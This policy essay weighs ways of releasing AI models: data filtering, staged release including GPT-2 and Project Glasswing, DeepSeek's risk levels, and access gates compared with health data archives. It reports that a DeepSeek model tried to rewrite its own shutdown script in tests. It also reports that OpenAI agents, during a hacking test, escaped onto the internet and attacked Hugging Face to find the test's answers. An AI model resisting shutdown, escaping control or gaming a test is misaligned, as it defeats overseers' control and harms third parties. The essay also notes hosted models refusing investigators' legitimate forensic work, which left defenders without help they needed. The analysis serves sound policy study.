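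The comparison with *Deep Ignorance* is not quite fair to data removal, because Moonshot AI started with a trained model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training. Whatever K3 had learned about hacking from its original training data was therefore probably still in the weights when Moonshot began removing hacking material. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their training data from the start. A developer that did the same for hacking might get a bigger effect, but would have to restart a very expensive training run.

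### Viruses and Evo 2

Removing training data is already common for models trained on genes and proteins instead of ordinary language. The best-known example is Evo 2, which was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. Its developers deliberately left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) uses Evo 2 as a test case for that reason. The omission weakened the model's predictions about human viruses, as Trump and colleagues note. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out viral proteins and found that performance fell similarly on viruses but changed little elsewhere.

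Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of filtering on another family of protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They found that it selectively weakens a model's performance on viruses but does not protect against someone who has the removed data.

Developers sometimes restrict a model's use on viruses without changing its training data. AlphaFold 3's website blocks predictions for certain viral proteins, according to *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper describing a model for studying viruses. This restriction does not affect someone running the downloaded weights.

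### Why facts are easier to remove than skills

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement from Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open-weight models, gives a likely reason why removing training data works better for biology than for hacking. Much of biology consists of particular findings, such as which conditions a procedure needs or what happened in a certain experiment. A model can't deduce these, just as a student couldn't deduce the boiling point of an unfamiliar liquid. They have to be in its training data, and a filter can remove the documents that contain them.

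Hacking depends more on understanding how programs work. A careful reader can find a program's flaws in its code, and a model trained to write and repair software gets a lot of practice at reading code this way. Deleting articles about cyberattacks removes some tricks and examples but leaves that understanding, which the developer wants to keep because customers pay for it. Colville similarly concludes from K3.1 Pro that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but can't stop it while general programming ability keeps improving.

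The line between the two is unlikely to stay fixed. Thinking Machines calls its idea a hypothesis, and warns that a capable model might reconstruct what a filter removed by reasoning from what remained. It must be possible to reconstruct some biological knowledge this way, since scientists predict results before they test them. Hacking also depends partly on plain facts, such as the details of a published flaw. A developer would have to test each ability separately, and again in each stronger model.

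Filtering training data can backfire when it targets habits rather than knowledge. Other researchers who filtered out rude and hateful text sometimes ended up with models that were easier to talk into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because being abusive, or agreeing to a harmful request, takes no precise knowledge, so a model can pick up the tendency from almost anything people write. A model may also need to have seen some bad behaviour to recognise and refuse it. If they are right, developers have good reason to filter out dangerous biological recipes, but should probably leave insults in the data and train the model to behave well afterwards.

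### What biologists and security workers lose

An access form is at least meant to distinguish vaccine researchers from terrorists, while removing data from a model's training set withholds the knowledge from both. A scientist who wants to predict how a human virus will mutate gets worse answers from Evo 2 than if its training data had included the missing viruses.

The *Deep Ignorance* tests can't show how large this loss is. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models kept school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genomics because those subjects overlapped too much with what they were trying to remove. Lost knowledge that a virologist would need therefore appears in the results as a success, if it appears at all. The strong filter was also crude, discarding about one web document in twelve for using suspicious words. Many of those documents must have been ordinary medicine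 or biology. The researchers accept that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss, though they expect better classifiers to reduce unnecessary filtering.

Legitimate users can recover part of what they lose. A laboratory can give its own papers to a filtered model, which will use them well. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive knowledge only when a trusted person is using it. Maiwald and colleagues describe confining the sensitive knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part from the public version and keep a complete version for approved users. Both approaches again require the difficult decision of whom to approve, but only for the minority who need the sensitive material.

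Specialists with enough money can also build what they need. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model that its developers trained themselves on viruses and judged a low risk, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. Training such a model does little to help a researcher who studies human viruses, or a hospital in a poor country that depends on what others publish.

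Security workers have a similar complaint. They often have to show that an attack would work to find out whether a flaw in their own software is serious, and Moonshot's test measures that same skill. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check old programs that rarely get a security review, but its cuts made K3.1 Pro worse at part of that job. The loss was small, and it is smaller for a team that can switch to DeepSeek's model, but an attacker can switch just as easily. A deeper cut would hurt defenders more, and would be hard to justify while an uncut model of similar strength is free to download.

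## What does releasing a model in stages achieve?

Staged release is useful if each stage either provides evidence about whether wider access would be safe or is used to make it safer, for example by repairing vulnerable software. A stage that does neither only delays the release.

Stages make most sense before a step that nobody can undo, such as publishing weights. Suppose a developer would otherwise publish at once, and there is a probability p that this would cause a loss L. An extra stage costs c in lost benefits and has a chance r of revealing the problem and changing the developer's mind. The stage is worth having if

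p × r × L > c

Suppose there is a 5% chance of losing 100 units, and waiting loses 2. A stage that is certain to catch the problem prevents an average loss of 5 units, so it is worth the wait. If the stage had a one in four chance of catching the problem, it would prevent an average loss of 1.25 units, which is less than waiting loses. These numbers are illustrative, and the formula leaves out false alarms and any preparation that would reduce L. But if the developer will release the model whatever the tests find, r is zero, and no amount of testing makes the stage worthwhile as a source of evidence.

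### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and withheld the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It then released them one at a time.

| 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI published around the same time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper describing the model |
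| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, and a simple program for detecting it |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release, and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A more accurate detector |

Other researchers could use the sample text to prepare for the largest version by training detectors for its writing six months before OpenAI released the model.

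OpenAI also partnered with four universities and institutes to study GPT-2. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI gave them the model under a non-commercial agreement, a secure way to generate text from the larger versions, or both, after extensive negotiation. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found the model's text. In its November announcement, OpenAI reported average credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The largest version scored only slightly higher than the 774-million one, which made OpenAI more inclined to release it.

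This result was directly relevant to the next release decision, as a stage's results should be. But it came from giving partners early access, and OpenAI could have obtained it without releasing the smaller versions to the public.

The public releases let OpenAI watch for misuse. It monitored forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns, and found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was building the tools to do it. The people who discussed it seemed to know little about machine learning. OpenAI acknowledged that this was weak evidence about more capable groups, because a state agency doesn't discuss its plans on a public forum. The findings are also what one would expect if GPT-2 had never been very dangerous.

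The detection results were less reassuring. OpenAI's best detector identified text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy, but OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99%. To see why, suppose that one message in a hundred is machine-written and that a detector misclassifies 5% of both human and machine text. Out of 10,000 messages, it flags 95 of the 100 written by machines and 495 of the 9,900 written by people, so more than four in five flagged messages were written by people.

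OpenAI had also said in August that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plan to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute did find that extremist groups could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI released the full model anyway. By then, withholding it would have achieved very little, because two students had already released their own copy.

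### A replica for $50,000

The students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, were taking master's degrees at Brown University and had never worked on language models. Between OpenAI's August and November releases, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and published the weights. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided.

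OpenAI had not released its training data, so the researchers who replicated GPT-2 built a substitute by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They adapted their training code from Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Their replica scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard texts they tested. They argued that withholding GPT-2 made sense only if it was hard to replicate, and that a great many people could have done the same.

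OpenAI said in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2, though none had publicly released a model of the largest size. One replicator, a student in Munich, had planned to publish but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. OpenAI's restriction lasted about six months because everyone who could have ended it chose not to, until one group decided to release its model.

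The last few months of the staged release did not delay anyone who could use the Brown replica. OpenAI acknowledged in November that other developers had released larger models since August, and said it was completing the stages to give the field a full example to learn from. The staged release did have some influence on others. Grover's developers released their own model gradually, and Hugging Face held back some of its models.

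Today, releasing a model like GPT-2 in stages would hardly delay replication. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said he could train a model comparable to GPT-2 in three hours for about $73, according to gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026).

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 was a much more serious attempt to use a stage for preparation. The model could find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. On 7 April, Anthropic offered it only to a restricted group of partners so that the software industry could prepare (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

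The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. In late May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners, by then about 50, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

Some partners repaired their own software quickly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

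Repairs to other people's software went far more slowly. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic and six outside firms checked 1,752 of these and found that more than 90% were real. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Serious flaws took about two weeks to patch on average. Many maintainers were already overwhelmed by poor bug reports written with AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

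The backlog then grew. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted 37,966 findings reported by Anthropic as of 9 November. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed, or about 0.6%. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes.

That percentage understates what the whole project achieved. Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than VulnCheck's total, so the count apparently leaves out repairs partners made to their own products. Some findings also need no repair. Anthropic had marked 1,654 as duplicates and withdrawn another 419, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. However, none of this explains why recorded fixes had almost stopped while thousands of new findings kept arriving.

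Early access helped most where the people with the model also controlled the code and had staff to fix it. Open-source maintainers lacked time to check reports and write fixes, so giving the model to more people who look for flaws would only have added to their backlog. The result of the formula for a defender-first window also depends heavily on how fast defenders can deploy their protection. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion when it expanded the project in June, saying it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

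Anthropic's first agreements required partners to keep their findings confidential. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports that the company allowed them to publish in May. This change allows companies outside the project to learn from flaws that partners find in similar software.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's results are evidence that it was much better than Anthropic's earlier model, but they don't cover competitors' models. The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because if only the developer can see the evidence from a stage, outsiders can't judge whether it justifies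 the next one.

In May Anthropic said it would make models of this class generally available only after developing stronger safeguards, which no company then had. That condition did not depend on how much software the partners had repaired. The safeguards could be ready while thousands of known flaws remained open, or still be missing long after the important ones had been fixed.

### Short stages and reversible ones

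OpenAI also began GPT-5.6 with a limited preview. Like Glasswing, this was a stage within hosted access, so the developer could still reverse it.

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights publicly eleven days after opening hosted access, and that step was irreversible. Maintainers needed two weeks, on average, to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so eleven days is too short for the average patch and leaves no time for users to install it. Even if Moonshot had reserved the model for defenders during that period, they would have had only about a 7% chance of finishing their protection first, according to Commey's formula at its baseline values.

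An eleven-day stage could reveal a fault that appears as soon as many people use a model, but it is too short for most of the preparation that would justify holding a dangerous model back. Users lost very little by waiting if Kimi K3 was safe to publish, but the delay is unlikely to have made much difference if it wasn't.

Little misuse during the hosted stage is also stronger evidence that hosted access is safe than that releasing the weights would be. People who plan serious harm have good reason to avoid a service that can monitor and report them, and to wait for the weights.

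### Fine-tuning before weights

Thinking Machines proposes another stage between using a hosted model and downloading it. In hosted fine-tuning, customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's computers. The company sells such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the idea, but the stage does fill a gap. Customers who can fine-tune a model can adapt it to specialised work and can also make it more dangerous, so the provider can learn more about the effects of making the weights public than it would from ordinary hosted use, while still controlling the model.

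The proposal gives each group a task:

| Who gets access | What they can do | What the stage should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders | Use the hosted model | Flaws found and systems repaired |
| Vetted defenders | Fine-tune the hosted model | Specialised tools for finding flaws or blocking misuse |
| Vetted safety researchers | Examine the model's internal workings | Knowledge of how its safeguards fail |
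| The public | Use the hosted model under monitoring | Signs of how people would misuse it without controls |

Fine-tuning has already helped defenders. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI fine-tuned its open gpt-oss models to make tools that check text against a safety policy.

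These stages do not have to end in open weights. At each point the developer is supposed to choose the most open form of access that the evidence supports, and a model it holds back now may become safer to release as society's defences improve. Thinking Machines also warns that developers have to move through the stages quickly, because lessons about an old model lose their value once much stronger models appear.

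The company has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, how to measure whether society is ready, or what should make a developer pause. It says it will publish a more detailed framework. Until it does, two developers with the same test results could both follow the proposal and reach opposite decisions.

When Thinking Machines released its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, it relied mainly on comparing them with models people could already download. It tested the models itself, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. Even those versions did about as well as existing open models on tests of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company said that matching existing models was not enough, so it also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle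 images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make a harmful skill easier to use. This was sensible, since two models with equal scores can differ a lot in how hard they are to run.

### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek has written the comparison with existing models into a formal policy. On 3 December 2026, it published a 12-page summary of how it will manage severe risks from its models. DeepSeek remains committed to open weights, but under the policy their release becomes harder to approve as a model's dangerous abilities grow.

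The policy covers four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model available and the leading closed models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that DeepSeek rates each area separately because a model with a mediocre overall score could still lead in one dangerous skill.

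| Level | Ability in the area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the leading closed ones | DeepSeek analyses the model against its red lines, reduces the risks and considers a staged release; its ethics committee must approve |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | DeepSeek must also document a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and its red lines |

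A red line here is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. Some of the categories come from a framework published by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

Under its risk management policy, DeepSeek approves hosted access and open weights separately, so a model may be approved for the first but not the second. This makes sense because many safeguards run on the provider's servers and don't come with the weights. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that every model DeepSeek intends to publish must be tested without those safeguards. The safeguards can make a large difference. About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them.

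The committee that must approve L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as security, law and product development, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also separates the people who test models from those who manage releases. But it relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits to decide whether the margin is wide enough, and it has not committed to publishing its full analysis for the most capable models. Outsiders will therefore often be unable to tell whether a model was published because of a wide margin or a lenient committee. Liu notes that it is not yet known whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

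Closed models are also harder to compare against. DeepSeek can download the strongest open model and test it without safeguards, but it can test a competitor's closed model only through hosted access. If the competitor's safeguards block part of a hacking test, the closed model will look weaker than it is. This error makes DeepSeek's policy stricter, because its own model will reach L3 sooner.

### When the reference model moves

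A rule based on the best existing models becomes looser whenever somebody releases a better one. On Moonshot's hacking test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash did slightly better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and both did far better than Kimi K3. Suppose DeepSeek judged hacking ability by this test alone, and Kimi K3 was the strongest open model. A new model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro would be at L2 or L3 and need the committee's approval. Once V4.1-Flash was available for download, the same model would be at L1. It would be just as able to help an attacker, and nobody would have repaired any software in the meantime.

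V4.1-Flash is also DeepSeek's own model. According to press reports, the policy's reference is the strongest open model available, whoever made it. A model that the committee approves at L2 could therefore become the reference that puts DeepSeek's next model at L1.

The boundary between L2 and L3 can also move without anyone publishing weights. If Anthropic or OpenAI offers a stronger hosted model with strict safeguards, a DeepSeek model that matched the previous leaders drops to L2. DeepSeek could then publish its weights without proving the L3 margin, even though its competitors had kept theirs private.

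These boundaries can move fast. AISI found that open models trail closed ones on hacking by four to seven months. If that gap holds, a model that DeepSeek holds back at L3 today will be matched on hacking by a downloadable model within about that time. Separate approval then works like a staged release with no set date, in which the model stays on DeepSeek's servers until other developers catch up.

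Loosening the rule in this way makes sense for a single developer, because holding back a model that others have already matched in public delays hardly anyone. But when several developers follow the same rule, the least cautious one determines how quickly the standard falls for everyone. The standard is also hard to raise again, because nobody can withdraw a reference model that people have already downloaded.

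Red lines could limit this drift because they describe a fixed amount of risk. But DeepSeek's policy requires the red-line analysis only at L2 and L3. If another company published a model that crossed a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model that also crossed it would be at L1, where only the ordinary safety assessment could stop it. DeepSeek could close this gap by checking every open-weight model against its red lines. It might still publish on the grounds that the harm was already done, but it would have to argue that openly to its own committee.

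### The evidence that stages depend on

Both schemes assume that developers will produce good evidence before they widen access. Few developers of open-weight models have done so. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Because most testing methods were designed for closed models, the study assessed the developers' testing against four criteria designed for the particular risks of open weights. One family met all four, and most met none.

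The researchers proposed these criteria themselves, so failing them does not prove that a model is dangerous or that its developer did no testing. Many of these families may also be too weak to need thorough tests. The review ended before DeepSeek published its policy, which might improve that company's results. Still, only one in 37 met the criteria, so basing release stages on evidence would change practice across nearly the whole field.

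With such a poor record, it is important to decide what happens when evidence is missing. If developers may move to the next stage unless tests reveal a problem, those that test least will move fastest, and their models will become the baseline that makes other releases easier to approve. Requiring a satisfactory result first gives developers a reason to test, but small laboratories and universities may be unable to afford it. A reasonable compromise is to demand the most evidence for models more capable than any already available for download, because those releases can add the most risk and usually come from developers with the money to test them.

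## What do gates cost legitimate users?

Gates mainly delay legitimate users' work or keep it from starting. The forms themselves take little time. The best figures come from archives of health and genetic data, which have vetted researchers for far longer than AI developers have. Two of the largest are dbGaP, an American government database that links people's genes to their traits and illnesses, and UK Biobank, which holds the records of 500,000 British volunteers.

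### Waiting for data

UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012 with a two-stage application, a separate payment for each stage and several layers of review. The process has since become much faster.

| When | Time from application to data |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 69 weeks |
| End of 2018 | 24 weeks |
| April 2020 | About 19 weeks |
| 2023 | 15 weeks |

The first two figures come from *The advantages of UK Biobank's open‐access strategy for health research* by Conroy, Sellors and colleagues (2019), several of whom worked for UK Biobank. They attribute the improvement to a single, simpler form and to letting the scientific staff approve routine requests without a committee. The 2020 figure is from Medicines Discovery Catapult's *Quick Guide* (2020), which also mentions a goal of 12 weeks by the end of that year. UK Biobank had still not reached that goal when *Atlas of plasma NMR biomarkers for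 health and disease* gave the 15-week average. Even so, UK Biobank cut the wait by more than three quarters while still reviewing every application.

Waits at dbGaP are similar. In a 2014 survey, *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, three quarters of the 80 users had waited four months or less the first time they applied. Only 32% agreed that applying was easy. The wait depends on which committee handles the request. In NIH's *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management*, one researcher complained that several committees answered within three working days, while the cancer data committee took two months, though its target was 21 working days.

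Sharing data across borders can add further delays. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* describes how a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, waited over six months for data from a Canadian partner because the transfer needed new agreements and approval from Canada's finance ministry.

### Forms, fees and refusals

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs dbGaP, has to estimate how much paperwork it imposes. NIH (2026) estimates that each request takes the researcher 45 minutes and an official at their institution 30, and that renewing or closing the project takes them about another half hour combined. With some 1,100 researchers each making four requests a year, the total is 8,085 hours, or about what four people work in a year, which is a small burden for a database of this importance.

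The estimate leaves out universities' own procedures. The University of California, San Diego, requires researchers to fill in its own form, *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests*, every time they need an official's signature. Ethics review also varies. In the 2014 survey, 16% of users had needed approval from a full ethics board, 38% had needed a quicker review, and 35% had needed none. They were all using the same database, so much of this difference probably reflects local habit more than risk.

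Reviewers are also short of time. In *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a survey of access committee members, 37% of committees put every request before the full membership, and 71% of members said the work wasn't in their job description. A request can therefore wait for weeks even though nobody spends more than an hour or two on it.

dbGaP charges nothing. UK Biobank charges £3,000, £6,000 or £9,000 for three years, depending on the data, and £500 for students and researchers in lower-income countries. Users also pay for computing on its platform.

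Outright refusal seems to be rare, at least at UK Biobank, which approved 99% of requests for data only, according to Conroy and colleagues. There is no reliable rejection rate for dbGaP. An early NIH presentation lists 30,374 requests submitted and 20,272 approved, but doesn't separate the rest into refused, withdrawn and pending requests.

Approved users rarely break the rules, as far as anyone knows. Up to July 2018, NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* counted 38 violations among 42,292 approved requests, and some of those were mistakes by the people who supplied the data. This 0.1% rate might mean that vetting works, that nearly all applicants were honest, or that the archive misses most abuse. In all three cases, almost everyone burdened by this gate is someone it was not meant to stop.

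### Work that never starts or can't be checked

An approval rate covers only people who applied. If 100 researchers could use a dataset, 30 of them don't bother to apply and the archive approves 99% of the rest, 69 get the data and the official refusal rate is 1%. (The 30 is invented, because nobody keeps a register of abandoned ideas.)

Interviews suggest that slow gates influence which questions researchers study, even when the archive refuses nobody. In *Data Access and Usage Practices Across a Cohort of Researchers*, a study at a Canadian children's hospital, 18 of 35 respondents named time as a barrier to getting data, and some reported waits of up to seven years. One had wanted to compare the hospital's patients with those of the whole province, but after years without progress the team "just gave up and moved on". In *The need to redefine genomic data sharing*, researchers said they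 tried their own data, their collaborators' data and open databases before applying to a restricted one.

Gates also make results harder to check, since a second team has to qualify, apply and perhaps pay before it can repeat an analysis. UK Biobank reduces this problem by requiring researchers to return their methods and any new data they derive, but only other registered users can use them.

Applicants give up some privacy as well. UK Biobank, for example, publishes a plain-language summary of every approved project. The volunteers deserve to know how people use their records, but a company may not want competitors to read about its plans.

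### When one user's breach shuts out everyone

In April 2026, three sellers offered UK Biobank data on Alibaba's Chinese shopping platforms, and at least one listing appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. The data contained no names or addresses, and UK Biobank doesn't believe anyone bought it. Financial Express' *Medical data of half a million British volunteers put up for sale* reports that the British technology minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament the data had come from "a legitimate download by a legitimately accredited organisation".

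UK Biobank barred the institutions responsible. According to Computer Weekly's *Medical data of half a million Britons on sale in China*, it also suspended its research platform for all users while it built better controls on what they could take out. More than six months later, in mid-November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the platform would reopen in stages, with fuller checks on researchers and their institutions. For anyone in the middle of a project, the interruption was longer than the original wait for access.

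An archive can interrupt researchers' work because it still controls the platform. A developer that hosts its model has the same control, so its users face the same risk as UK Biobank's researchers. If the weights leak, the developer can't interrupt the work of people who already have them, whether their use is legitimate or not.

### What carries over to AI models

Most of the delay comes from queues and signatures, so an AI developer can shorten it without lowering its standards. But dbGaP handles only about 4,500 requests a year, and if just one in a thousand downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models needed a human decision, reviewers would face more than that every day. Many of those downloads are automatic, but even a small fraction of the total would overwhelm a committee like dbGaP's.

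Waiting also reduces the value of a model more than that of health records, which often become more useful with age. UK Biobank, for example, expected its volunteers' recorded cases of dementia to rise from 4,300 in 2016 to 43,400 in 2026. But a model loses its advantage within months. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months on average in early 2026, so a researcher who waited 15 weeks for a leading model would receive it shortly before an ungated equivalent was expected.

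An applicant's purpose is also harder to review for a language model. A medical researcher can usually describe a study in advance, but people use a language model for whatever tasks come up. UK Biobank faced a mild version of this problem. It first required a precise research question, then relaxed the rule as more researchers wanted to explore the data without one.

Health archives make researchers wait because they made promises to the people in the records. That is the strongest reason for accepting delay, and it mostly doesn't apply to model weights, which are usually gated to prevent misuse. Users of a gated model can also often turn to a substitute, which limits what they lose, whereas scientists waiting for UK Biobank data have no equivalent source.

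Gates can also break software, because programs often download models automatically. Longpre and colleagues mention vLLM, a popular tool for running language models, which fetches a small model from Meta during its routine tests. If a developer gates a model like that, every program that downloads it needs an approved user's credentials and stops working when the approval ends. An engineer can usually fix this in minutes, provided somebody notices and the approval doesn't depend on a reviewer. There is no good count of how often this happens.

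### What people do with weights

Hosted access is enough for most people who just want answers, but several kinds of work normally require the weights. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people looked inside a model to see how it produces its answers, found weaknesses in its safeguards, and developed cheaper ways to run and fine-tune it. Another team can also repeat an experiment years later with the same downloaded weights, whereas a provider can change or retire a hosted model at any time.

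Lee and colleagues also studied why people use open models by analysing 134 discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own computers. Members valued reliability, privacy, freedom from a provider's content rules and the chance to experiment. These members are enthusiasts, and a hospital or bank may have other priorities, but it would probably value privacy and reliability too.

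The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows the value of these advantages in an emergency. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test with their safeguards switched off when they escaped onto the internet and attacked the platform to look for the answers. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted about four days. Hugging Face's staff then had to make sense of a log of more than 17,000 events.

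The investigators first tried leading hosted models, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They had to send the models large amounts of real attack code, and the models refused much of it because the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The team then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. They used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, identify which passwords and keys the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours, while such work usually takes days.

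Because Hugging Face ran the model on its own systems, the log, which referred to stolen credentials, also never left them. That would have been a benefit even if no hosted model had refused.

The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need weights, but it is weaker evidence against gates on downloading them. Safeguards on hosted models blocked the investigators. Giving vetted security workers fuller access to those models could solve the problem of refusals, but the workers would still be sending secrets to another company. Hugging Face itself says the episode is no argument against those safeguards, and it advises other defenders to choose a capable model and have it ready before an attack. A team that does so could get through a slow gate in advance, but if a team first applies on the day of the break-in, a review of a few days could take as long as the whole attack.

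### Do users accept a gate or leave?

People who dislike a gate can use another model, and there are plenty to choose from. Whether many do is surprisingly hard to establish.

*The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024), the largest study of licences, compared activity such as downloads, likes and discussions across some 340,000 models on Hugging Face in October 2023. Models with permissive licences had the most activity. Those with restrictive licences had less, but still more than models with no licence, which made up 65% of the models on the platform. This suggests that licence conditions don't simply drive users away.

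This is probably because the licence indicates who made the model. Companies with popular models have lawyers who write restrictive terms, while someone uploading a hobby experiment leaves the licence field blank. About 70% of all the models had no downloads. A restrictive licence is also not the same as a gate. Many models with restrictive licences can be downloaded with one click, and Apertus is gated but has a permissive licence.

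Downloads have since moved towards Chinese models, many of which have permissive licences and no gate. According to Lambert and Brand, Chinese models had 97 million cumulative downloads in March 2025, compared with 177 million for American models. A year later, Chinese models had 1.15 billion and American models had 723 million. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama, which requires approval to download, and by March 2026 Qwen had nearly twice as many downloads.

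It would be easy to conclude that Meta's forms sent users to Alibaba. The timing fits several other explanations at least as well:

- **Quality:** the best Chinese open models passed the best American ones in user ratings in December 2024, before the downloads did.
- **Size:** Qwen offers many small models that run on ordinary machines. In February 2026, six of them had as many downloads as everything from six rival organisations put together.
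- **Pace:** Alibaba kept releasing new models while Meta released few.

The figures also depend on how downloads are counted. Longpre and colleagues, who count each user only once a day, found a narrow Chinese lead among models created in the year to August 2025. Chinese models had 17.1% of downloads and American models had 15.8%. Their data end before most of the later gap opened.

Earlier events suggest the opposite. In 2024, users moved in large numbers from the French company Mistral's permissively licensed models to Llama 3, which had a gate and a list of banned uses. Lambert and Brand also compare each model's downloads with a target for its size. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, an ungated American model, reached about 17 to 20 times its target, while China's DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs despite permissive licences. People seem willing to accept a light gate for a model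 they want, and open access alone doesn't create demand for a model.

None of these studies compares the same model with and without a gate, which would be necessary to isolate the gate's effect. Hugging Face could make this comparison because it knows when developers turn gates on and off and how downloads change afterwards. It would also need to count downloads of repackaged copies, or it would mistake people who got the model from someone else's page for people who gave up.

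### Cheaper ways to restore what is lost

A developer that won't publish its weights has three options that carry much less risk than full release. Each restores a different part of what users lose.

| Alternative | What it restores | What users still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | Adapting the model to specialised work | Privacy from the provider, offline use, a view of the model's internals |
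| Secure research environment | Studying the real model or data, and repeating other approved teams' work | Quick access, and use on their own machines |
| Small "analog" model | Looking inside a related model, teaching, building safety tools | The abilities of the full model |

Hosted fine-tuning, which Thinking Machines already sells, suits a company that wants a model to learn the company's style or field, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs to see the weights.

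A secure research environment is a set of computers on which approved people can work with sensitive material but can't freely take it away. UK Biobank has required nearly all its users to work this way since late 2024. Researchers still have to wait for approval. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* describes a similar service for dementia research, where decisions took a median of 28 days and an average of 40, so a minority of requests took far longer. Once an agreement was signed, access typically followed within 24 hours if the data were already loaded. Most of the 42 studies on the platform had agreed to use the same legal contract, so applicants didn't have to negotiate a new one each time.

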